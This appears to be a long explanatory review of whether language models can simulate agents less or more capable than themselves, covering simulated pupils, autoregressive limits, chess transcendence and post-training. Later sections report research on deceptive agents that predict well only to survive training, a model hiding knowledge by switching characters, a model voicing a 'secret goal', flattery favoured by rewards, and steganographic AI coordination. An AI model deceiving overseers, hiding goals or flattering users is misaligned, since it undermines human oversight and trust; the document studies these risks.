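Most of the people that text-davinci-003 simulated gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the same pattern, which Aher and colleagues call a hyper-accuracy distortion. The base model did not show it, and on the three questions in the table its guesses were even more scattered than real people's. The researchers therefore suspect that post-training caused the distortion. The comparison supports this but does not prove it, because OpenAI had not published exactly how the models differed.

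In another of their experiments, by contrast, the better predictor simulated people who were worse at maximising their income, because that is how real people behave. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Someone who only wanted money would accept any positive offer, but real people often reject low ones. The two smallest models simulated people who nearly always accepted, however low the offer. The most capable model in this experiment simulated people who usually accepted at least half the money and rarely accepted a tenth or less.

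Fine-tuning on human choices can make a language model better at predicting them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a Llama language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers then tested Centaur on a game in which people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards, a structure missing from its training data. Centaur's average loss was 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the original Llama and 0.98 for a model that psychologists had designed for such tasks. What Llama had learned from text did not prevent Centaur from predicting ordinary people's imperfect choices.

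*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Because Centaur proposes no mental mechanisms, it could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from humans. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but the same flexibility helps the prediction thesis, which needs a method that works for many kinds of agent and does not require it to explain any of them.

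### Simulated pupils

Research on simulated pupils provides the strongest evidence that current models struggle to act less capable than they are. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian children aged about 8 to 11, who had given nearly 72,000 answers to reading questions. They prompted each model to answer as a typical child of 10 or 11 would, and warned it that the child might sometimes be wrong. The children in the main comparison group answered 68.7% of questions correctly, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

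The models also failed to reproduce the variation between children. Random guessing scored only 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the children's than any model's was. The more capable models seemed less like children, since GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3.7-Flash scored higher than Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite.

Asking a model to do badly may not help much, because its mistakes can differ from those of the people it is meant to imitate. According to research reviewed in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), such prompts can lower a model's score without reliably reproducing learners' errors. The weakened versions of Stockfish had the same problem. Balog and Bakken had more success by restricting the information available to the model. To imitate a child's limited working memory, their system extracts a limited number of statements from the text and answers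 from those alone. This brought several models' results significantly closer to the children's.

A more detailed description of the pupil does not solve the problem either. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of the child's knowledge, reasoning and misconceptions. The sample included only conversations in which the simulation had departed from its profile at least once. In two of the three lessons, most departures made the pupil too competent. In the third, an addition lesson, 44% did.

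They then replayed some of these failures with several models. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original failures, showed too much competence 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and about 90% of the time when it also saw the original conversation. A teacher's hints are supposed to lead a child to the right answer, so a longer conversation may give the model more reasons to drop the misconception.

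In contrast to Balog and Bakken, Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally stayed closer to the profile. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can hold a listed misconception partly by following instructions, which capable models tend to do better, but a model asked to simulate a typical child has to work out what such a child would get wrong. More reasoning did not consistently help. In conversations, GPT-5.5 broke character slightly more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

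### Where the extra competence comes from

An accurate predictor would not produce pupils like these. Suppose a question has two possible answers and 68.7% of children choose the right one. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 97% has an expected log loss of about 1.12 nats, compared with 0.62 for a model that assigns it 68.7%. The first model predicts the children badly, and training on enough of their answers would correct it.

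Most training text contains few children's test answers. Reading tests on the web are more likely to come with an answer key than with answers from ten-year-olds. Given a test question, a base model might therefore predict the correct answer, since an answer key is the more likely continuation. That would be a good prediction of the document, but not of what a child would write. A better prompt could look like a particular child's answer sheet, with several mistakes already on it.

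The wording of the request could also raise the scores. If most children answer each question correctly, the typical answer is always right, even though the typical child gets some questions wrong. A model that followed the request literally would therefore score 100%, for the same reason that Maia plays above the level of the players it predicts. Asking the model what percentage of children would choose each answer would test whether it can predict their mistakes.

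The sampling method explains less. Balog and Bakken used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers more likely by raising each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling. In the two-answer example, this would increase the share of correct answers from 68.7% to only about 75%.

More information about a person does help to predict them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans and found that the simulations improved when they used people's detailed accounts of themselves. The study compared each simulation's accuracy with how consistently the person repeated their answers two weeks later. This is a sensible standard, because people's inconsistency is part of the entropy that no predictor can remove.

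Vague prompts cannot fully explain these failures, since Xu and colleagues' profiles were explicit. Post-training is the more likely cause. Developers train assistants to be helpful and correct, and an assistant may keep giving correct answers even when someone asks it to play a child who would get them wrong. The base model's scattered guesses in Aher and colleagues' study also support this explanation, but that study is old, and its base model may have had less knowledge than newer ones. A better test would compare how a recent base model and its post-trained version simulate the same pupils.

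If post-training is the main cause, better prompts may not be enough. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that simulated novices can drift towards expertise when a system relies mainly on prompts and does not change what the model knows. One remedy is to remove knowledge. Another may be to train the model on novices' behaviour from the start, as with Maia, which learned chess from weak players' games and so had no strong play to unlearn.

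### The capability an agent shows and the capability it takes to predict it

Removing knowledge could even make some simulations worse, because simulating a confused person accurately can take more understanding than the person has. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so that 52 − 37 comes to 25. To simulate this pupil, a model has to identify the faulty rule, apply it to new problems such as 81 − 46 (which comes to 45), and predict which of the teacher's hints would change the pupil's mind. A model that had lost the ability to subtract would give different wrong answers from the pupil's.

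The capability that an agent displays is therefore a poor guide to how much capability a predictor needs:

| What the model predicts | Capability on display | What accurate prediction takes |
|---|---|---|
| A man who chooses his lunch by rolling a die | None | Six equal probabilities |
| A pupil with a faulty subtraction rule | Little | Knowing the rule and when the pupil would abandon it |
| A chess grandmaster | A great deal | Finding moves about as good as the grandmaster's |
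| Next week's weather | None, since it is not an agent | A great deal of knowledge about the atmosphere |

As a predictor's loss falls towards the minimum, the predictor usually has to become more capable, because it learns the easiest patterns first and the remaining ones are harder. It may use the added capability to predict a grandmaster's next move, or to work out why a child keeps getting the same wrong answer. A model that reliably predicted the grandmaster's moves could also play them, but a model that predicts the child's mistakes does not have to make mistakes itself.

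## Whether simulated agents can exceed the predictor or its data

According to the other half of janus's clause, a simulated agent can be no more competent than the model's power allows. "Power" could mean several things. The limit might be the ability of the people who wrote the training text, since a model that learns only from human writing seems to have nothing better to copy, but *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short online post, argues against this view. The limit might instead be what the model can compute in a single step, when it calculates the probabilities for one token. Or it might be what the model can compute over many steps, when it can write down intermediate results and read them back.

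### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting internet text can require more intelligence than any of its writers had. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first, so it has to factor that number to predict 89.

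This is easy with two-digit primes. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no known method would factor the product in a reasonable time. A model that cannot factor it has to spread its probability over roughly $10^{297}$ possible primes and loses nearly 1,000 bits on that line, while a model that could factor it would lose none. Training therefore keeps rewarding better factoring long after the model can do everything the writer did.

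The same is true of more ordinary texts. A scientist writing a paper only has to report an experiment's result, whereas a model has to predict it. Likewise, a journalist can describe yesterday's events without having been able to predict them.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. Some commenters objected that greater than human ability would help with being a human too, since a more intelligent person would do better at it. They accepted the more modest claim that prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. One noted that the same is true of playing chess or calculating digits of pi. The argument therefore shows that the training task does not itself limit models to human ability, but it does not show how capable any particular model will become.

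It also leaves open what the simulated agent can do. Suppose a model did learn to factor very large numbers. The character it simulates still makes her list by multiplying primes, so if another character asked her to factor a 600-digit number, a faithful simulation would have her say she couldn't. But if a user started a new line of her list with that number, the model would complete the line with the right factors. The text would then show an ability that the model has but the simulated person lacks.

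### What a single step can compute

If the model cannot factor, it will simulate the list's author badly, because the primes it writes will not match the products. Gabriel Wu proves this in *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* (2023):

1. Suppose a model could quickly produce lines of the list, one token at a time, with the right probabilities.
2. Someone who wanted to factor a number could give the model that number as the start of a line.
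3. A product has only one pair of prime factors, so the model would have to continue with them.
4. So the model could factor large numbers quickly, which cryptographers believe to be impossible.

The order of the tokens matters. If each line gives the primes first, the model can choose them at random and then multiply. If the product comes first, the model cannot choose the primes in advance and remember them, because only the visible text carries over from one step to the next. Wu suggests that detective stories raise the same difficulty. A novelist who knows the culprit can easily invent clues, but a model that writes the clues first has to keep working out whom they could point to.

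*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020) argues that a model that computes each probability quickly cannot represent text whose next-symbol probabilities are hard to compute. Training with more data or computation does not remove this limit.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a version of Wu's result and a more encouraging one. If some small network can look at the next $k$ tokens and tell the model's writing from real text noticeably better than chance, a somewhat larger model could use that network to lower its log loss. So if a moderate increase in size would barely lower the loss, no such network exists. The model size needed for this guarantee grows only polynomially with $k$ and does not depend on document length.

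This seems to conflict with the factoring example, since a small network can easily check a line by multiplying the primes. The theorem keeps the model small but allows it to run for a very long time. Its bound on the running time grows faster than exponentially with $k$.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can do without $k$ bits of private memory if it does about $2^k$ times as much computation. Ten bits can therefore be replaced by about 1,000 times as much computation, which is not enough to make factoring easy. A model that can insert tokens anywhere avoids the problem without any private memory, because it can write the primes first and then put their product in front of them.

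Their results also show an exception to the prediction thesis. A spy might use a laptop to hide encrypted messages in ordinary-looking letters. If the encryption is secure, a model that writes from left to right with little private memory cannot reproduce such letters accurately for every message, even if it knows the public key and the message. The obstacle is the hidden calculation rather than the agent's competence, since the spy need not be very intelligent. Arnon and colleagues see a possible safety benefit, because the same limit would make it harder for AI agents to coordinate in secret.

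### What many steps add

Wu's simplest proposed remedy is to let the model write notes hidden from the reader. The model can then choose the primes in its notes and print their product first.

Notes also allow more computation. A model that can do only one division per step could still factor 8633 by trying the primes in turn, and would find the factor 89 on the 24th attempt. The same method would take far too many steps for a 600-digit product, so extra steps extend what the model can compute but don't remove the limit. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) considers the extreme case where the text can grow without limit. The model reads through a window that moves along the text, and adds each new symbol at the far end. The text it has not yet read serves as memory, and with enough of it a language model can carry out any computation that a computer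 can.

A simulated agent can therefore solve problems that the model could not solve in one step, if the agent thinks in writing. Published text usually leaves out this thinking. Yudkowsky points out that people spend hours or days on some texts, whereas GPT-4 has to predict each token in perhaps 200 consecutive steps of calculation. janus argues that asking for a finished article from the distant future is probably a poor way to solve a hard problem, because articles do not present ideas in the order in which anyone could discover them. janus suggests having the model simulate someone working on the problem instead. Hubinger and colleagues agree that step-by-step reasoning extends what a model can do, but warn that users can trust the reasoning only if they can trust whoever the model is predicting at each step.

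If "power" means everything the model can do over many sampled steps, janus's upper bound is true almost by definition, since the model and the sampling loop produce everything a simulated agent does. The bound is false if "power" means what the model can do in one step.

### Foreseeing a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not predict its moves that precisely, but they could predict that it would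 probably win.

The entry then describes a second player, RandomBlue. At each turn, a forecaster gives a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its move from those probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing about chess could give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. These forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but RandomBlue would play random legal moves.

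Even a forecaster who knows a lot about chess should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to do much worse, although the forecasts for their next moves are identical. When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found a strength in the move that the forecaster missed, whereas RandomBlue, making the same move, has probably just drawn a bad one.

A predictor produces RandomBlue when it simulates a player better than itself. Suppose a model always assigns a probability of 0.95 to the move Deep Blue will choose. This is far better than any real chess predictor, but the model would still have only about a 13% chance of matching 40 moves in a row. Some of the moves that differ will be nearly as good, but a single blunder can lose a game. This may be why the chess model Allie, without search, played well below the level of the experts it was simulating.

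Similarly, a model writing prose may correctly predict that a brilliant general will win the war, but write orders for her to give that would lose a real war.

In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, however, an ordinary player may already know the best moves, so a more intelligent opponent cannot surprise them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also says only that the programmers could not predict a superhuman chess program's moves "without machine aid". They could have found Deep Blue's next move by running it. Similarly, a language model that can run a chess engine can simulate players far better than itself.

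### Models that outplay the people they learned from

A predictor can still exceed the ability of the people who produced its data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on the moves of human chess games from Lichess. The models saw each game only as text, without a board or the rules. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. When the researchers set the temperature close to zero, so that each model nearly always produced its most likely continuation, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a level of about 1500. The 1500 model did not exceed the level of the players in its training data.

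The improvement comes from combining many players' judgements. Suppose Ann and Ben each know what to do in half of all positions, and in the other half choose at random among five moves. A model that learns equally from both gives these chances of playing the best move:

| Player | Positions Ann knows | Positions Ben knows | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
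| Model, sampling from its predictions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model, always choosing the likeliest move | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every position, the best move gets more votes than any other, so the model plays perfectly if it always chooses the likeliest move. If it samples, it is no better than Ann or Ben. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds generally when every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question. If $R(f_i)$ is the average score of expert $i$ out of $k$, then a model $\bar f$ that has learned their average behaviour perfectly scores

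$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

They also prove that a low enough temperature lets the model beat the best expert if the experts know different things, as Ann and Ben do, or if a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes chooses at random. A low temperature does not help if most experts make the same mistake, which may be why the third model failed to improve. They found that moves were less varied in the games with a rating limit of 1500, and suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who does so.

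Most of the gain came from a few positions. Choosing the most likely move raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues stress that their method removes errors and provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. Like Maia, the stronger player in effect takes a majority vote among many players, so it does not simulate any individual in the data.

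In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two further ways to exceed the data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world, which let them control what each expert knew. Combining votes worked well here too. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, it was only about as accurate as a single expert.

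Experts may also write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field. A model that samples from accurate predictions will be right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ of the time in both fields, whereas each expert averages 60% across the two. The model doesn't need a low temperature to do this, because the better-informed author writes most of the text in each field. In the experiments, models could become highly accurate this way even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts.

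The third way is to combine facts when no single person knows all of them. If one expert writes that a composer was born in a certain town, and another writes which river runs through that town, a model could work out which river runs through the composer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model may do this if learning the separate facts is simpler than memorising every combination. Of the three ways, this comes closest to producing new knowledge, and it depends on how the model generalises.

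### Asking for a high score

janus's own example of exceeding the data is the Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of what agents did and what rewards they received. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Decision Transformer*, each action in the records comes with the total reward that the agent went on to collect. After training, a user enters a high total, and the model predicts what an agent that was about to earn that much would do.

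In a simple demonstration, the Decision Transformer learned from random walks around a small network of points, with a penalty for each step before reaching the goal. When the researchers asked for the highest possible score, it took the shortest route. janus wrote that the model had achieved the best results in its field despite learning from random behaviour.

A commenter corrected this, pointing out that Chen and colleagues used random data only in the simple demonstration. Their robot-control experiments used records from agents that had already learned something. When the commenter's own team trained the model on random data for such tasks, it reached only 4% of its performance with expert data. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes methods of this kind as "comparatively weak on random data".

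Asking for a high score helps when the data is of mixed quality. On one simulated robot, the Decision Transformer was trained on records ranging from an agent's first attempts to moderate skill. It scored 82.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while plain imitation scored 27.6. When trained only on records from a moderately skilled agent, it scored 67.6, and imitating the best tenth of the records scored 65.9. The method therefore seems to work largely by picking out the best behaviour in the data.

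This explains why random data was enough in the demonstration but not for the robots. If the shortest route takes three turns with four choices at each, one random path in 64 will follow it. A robot that moves at random will almost never walk well.

A good plan may also need to combine parts of different records. Suppose one traveller goes straight from a cabin to a ford and then gets lost, while another wanders to the ford and then goes straight to a lighthouse. The best route from the cabin to the lighthouse combines the two direct stretches, but nobody who started at the cabin got a high score, so the data does not link heading for the ford with a high score from the cabin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the "central limitation" of the approach.

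*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) adds that the approach fails when results depend on chance. Suppose a job always pays £50, while a bet pays £100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Everyone in the data who earned £100 took the bet. A model asked to act like someone who earns £100 will therefore bet every time and earn £10 on average.

### Asking for a more capable author

A user might try to get superhuman work from a language model by describing a superhuman author. The prompt could say that the greatest mathematician who ever lived wrote the following proof of an open conjecture. In the training text, documents that begin like this are mostly fiction, jokes and mistaken proofs by amateurs. An accurate predictor would therefore continue with a human's idea of what a great mathematician might write.

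This differs from Vinge's problem, in which the model lacks the ability. Here the model might be able to prove the theorem but predict an author who could not. A more powerful model may solve Vinge's problem, but it could make this one worse, because it would be better at recognising that an ordinary person wrote the prompt. Such prompts can still draw out knowledge that the model already has.

Stronger evidence of ability would work better than a description. If the prompt contained several correct proofs beyond any human mathematician, the most likely author would be a person or system that could write another. But the user would need to have those proofs already, and the author might be an AI that nobody should trust.

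Users really want a text that *is* correct, not one that claims to be. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that meeting a condition on a whole text can be hard even when every next-token probability is easy to compute. Let $G$ be the event that the finished text passes some test, such as being a valid proof. To write only texts that pass, the model would have to choose each token $x_i$ with probability

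$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, G) = P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \cdot \frac{P(G \mid x_{\le i})}{P(G \mid x_{<i})}$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before that token and $x_{\le i}$ includes it. The fraction measures how much the token improves the chance that the whole proof will work. Judging this at the first line of a difficult proof may be as hard as finding the proof, and the words "here is a valid proof" do not make it any easier.

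The user can avoid this calculation by sampling many complete texts and keeping those that pass. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one success. The result could be better than anything in the training data, whoever the model was simulating. But this works only if the model sometimes produces a correct text and the user can reliably recognise one. A computer can check a formal proof, but no comparable test exists for advice on governing a country.

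## Whether the prediction version applies to today's models

The prediction orthogonality thesis is about models whose objective is prediction. A base model fits that description if its training has worked as intended. The assistants most people use fit it less well because they have also gone through post-training. If post-training only changes which characters a model tends to simulate, much of the thesis still applies to assistants. If post-training instead turns the model into an agent with its own goal, the classical thesis describes the result better.

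### Whether a base model has goals

If a base model were an agent that wanted to predict text accurately, instrumental convergence suggests that it would try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off. janus argues that training gives the model no incentive to do any of this. The training text is already written, so the model's predictions can't affect what it sees next.

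In the bus campaigners example, the best predictor's average loss on the next word is 1 bit after "red blue" but only 0.50 bits after "red red". A model that could choose its own test documents could halve this loss by picking ones that open with "red red". Training cannot reinforce this choice, because the model never gets to make it. The model's outputs affect its inputs only later, when the sampling loop feeds them back, and by then its parameters no longer change.

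This argument concerns what training rewards, and a network can earn a low loss for more than one reason. janus therefore assumes that the model really has learned to predict and has acquired no other aim. Hubinger and colleagues list several kinds of system that could make equally good predictions during training, including these:

| Possible system | Why it predicts well in training | What it might do differently later |
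|---|---|---|
| A predictor of the world | It outputs what it expects its source of data to show | Nothing, if it has understood the source correctly |
| An agent that maximises long-run accuracy | Good predictions serve its goal | Predict badly now to make later text easier to predict |
| A deceptive agent with some other goal | Good predictions help its goal survive training | Stop predicting when something else would serve its goal better |

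They think deception is less likely with prediction than with most other objectives. A network that predicts well must contain a detailed model of the world. Given that model, the goal of predicting the next token takes very little extra information to specify, whereas a goal like satisfying human preferences takes a great deal. A training process that favours simple solutions is therefore less likely to produce a system that has some simpler goal and predicts well only as a means to it. Pre-training also scores each prediction separately, which does not directly encourage planning.

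A predictor also has to represent how events become training text, including in situations unlike any it has met, and this may be harder to specify than the goal itself. A deceptive agent could work out what to output as it went along, but it would need a way to measure its own goal, such as counting paperclips. Because people plan ahead, a model that predicts them well must contain machinery for long-term planning, which further training might repurpose. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that training a predictor won't produce a deceptive agent, but they would want to inspect the network's internals to check.

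### Reward training as conditioning

In a common form of post-training, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if only the score mattered, the best model would always produce the single highest-scoring text, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Such a model could no longer simulate a range of characters.

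Developers can prevent this collapse by adding a penalty for departing from the base model. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to a text $x$, let $\pi(x)$ be the trained model's probability, and let $r(x)$ be the reward. The training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the model with the highest possible $J$ is

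$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. The base model supplies the prior, and the reward takes the place of the evidence.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for agents that pass through a series of states. The main steps are:

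1. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $r(x) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\ln Z$.
2. Substituting this into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}$.
3. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model.

The simplest case is a strict rule, such as a reward that rules out every text containing a swear word and treats all other texts alike. The best model then never swears, and the relative probabilities of the remaining texts stay the same. Sampling from the base model and discarding every text that breaks the rule would give the same result. The trained model is still a predictor, but it predicts text from a world without swearing, as the base model would if given a very effective prompt.

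With a softer reward, the outcome depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose a base model responds to a question by rambling 89% of the time, answering plainly 10%, and flattering the user 1%. The reward is 0 for rambling, 1 for a plain answer, and 1.02 for flattery, because the people who supplied the preferences slightly preferred flattery to a plain answer.

| Model | Rambling | Plain answer | Flattery |
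|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Best model with β = 1 | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| Best model with β = 0.1 | 0.04% | 89% | 11% |
| Best model with β = 0.001 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

janus noted in 2022 that leading developers used very small penalties, such as 0.001 in a paper from Anthropic, or perhaps none at all. In Bayesian terms, a weight of 0.001 means counting the same evidence 1,000 times. A trivial bias in the reward can then overwhelm everything the base model had learned about which answers are likely. Such biases are hard to avoid, since in two projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, the people comparing answers agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

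Training also stops well short of the best possible model, so the result depends on both the formula and the path training took. The formula gives only the probabilities of texts, not how a network produces them. Two networks could produce identical text during training, one by predicting a helpful character and the other by pursuing a goal that being helpful happened to serve.

Hubinger and colleagues call the claim that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor, conditioned on something that earns reward, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". They consider it plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. First, a network that starts out predicting a helpful agent might keep that agent's planning machinery, lose its other predictive abilities, and use the machinery directly to choose its own actions. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the reward training should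 make this less likely, because the network would still need those other abilities. Second, the condition might be too complicated. Post-training has to store the condition in the network, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside. An agent with a simple goal that worked out for itself what would earn reward might take less information to store than the condition would.

### A selected character or a new agent

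Those who think post-training selects a character see the assistant as one more simulated agent. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers described this character in so little detail that the models had to fill in much of it, partly from what people write about language models. Marks and colleagues develop a similar view, the persona selection model, in which the network treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Emergent misalignment fits this model well, because a person who slips insecure code into someone's program is more likely than most to be malicious.

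Plain statements about the character can have the same effect as examples of its behaviour. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

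Fiction seems to contribute too. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think it came from familiar portrayals of AI. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better. This is some evidence against the view of Evan Hubinger, who agreed with nostalgebraist on most points but doubted that talking about future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

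Measurements inside the networks also support the selection view. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the average internal activity of three open models as they played each of 275 characters. The characters differed most along one direction, with bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants and reviewers. Shifting activity toward the assistant end in two base models, which had not undergone post-training, made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. So the direction already meant something like "helpful professional" before post-training made use of it.

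Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. In simulated conversations about coding, the models stayed near the assistant's usual position, but they drifted when users described emotional troubles or asked them to reflect on their own nature. Marks and colleagues report that earlier work on "persona vectors" found similar directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Prompts and training both shifted a model's character along these directions, as expected if training worked like a permanent prompt.

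The rival view is that the network itself has become an agent and the assistant is a part it plays. Marks and colleagues call the extreme version the "shoggoth" view, after a fictional alien creature, because the agent's goals might be nothing like a human character's. Reinforcement learning can create agents without any characters to select from, as it has with networks that learned chess or Go without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues think post-training is more likely to adapt the characters a model already has, because most current training rewards what a helpful person might do in conversation. They expect this to become less certain as developers do more post-training.

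A middle possibility is that the goal lies in how the model chooses which character to simulate. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would then hide what it knows, even though neither character lies.

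One experiment is evidence against the simplest form of the selection view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether the assistant must solve a problem about dice (heads) or help to poison a city's water supply (tails). The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The tendency held across many versions of the test, whereas the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. Because the model was completing the user's words, not the assistant's, it should have treated the coin as fair if it was simply predicting text.

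This may mean that the network has preferences of its own, but Marks and colleagues offer milder explanations. The assistant's traits might carry over to other characters, or the model might have learned to expect stories that go the way the assistant would like. Reward training could create such an expectation, because its formula raises the probability of whole texts that earn more reward, including any early words that lead to them. If conversations that follow "heads" earn more than those that follow "tails", conditioning on reward makes "heads" more likely, even though nobody in the text can influence the coin. But developers normally train only the assistant's replies, so the model would have had to extend the pattern to the user's words.

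### Which characters a post-trained model can still play

If post-training only changes which character a model plays by default, a suitable prompt should still bring out the others. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about economics. In one task, each model answered as individual members of the public, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, it estimated directly what share of the public would choose each option. The table shows the average error, the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey.

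| Model | Playing individuals: base | Playing individuals: post-trained | Estimating shares: base | Estimating shares: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion) | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion) | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The post-trained models were much worse at playing individuals, even though two of the three were better at describing the group. They had kept the knowledge but no longer expressed it through varied characters. They also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. The base models' error was about the same as the 0.271 that results from assuming every option is equally popular, although they did better than that assumption on a measure that penalizes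 near misses less.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may play the assistant playing a member of the public, so that every answer passes through one character. They also consider a simpler explanation, that post-training makes outputs less varied without involving any character. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues provide evidence that reduced variety is not the full explanation. They tested how well models predicted nearly 26 million responses by about 208,000 people in psychology experiments. Post-trained models almost always predicted the responses less accurately than their base models did. The answer they rated most likely was also right less often, which would not have happened if post-training had only made the models more confident in that answer.

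The average effect was small, but for models trained to follow instructions it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Centaur's success at predicting people's choices shows that post-training does not have to have this effect. The loss therefore seems to come from what developers reward, which may also explain why the simulated pupils knew too much.

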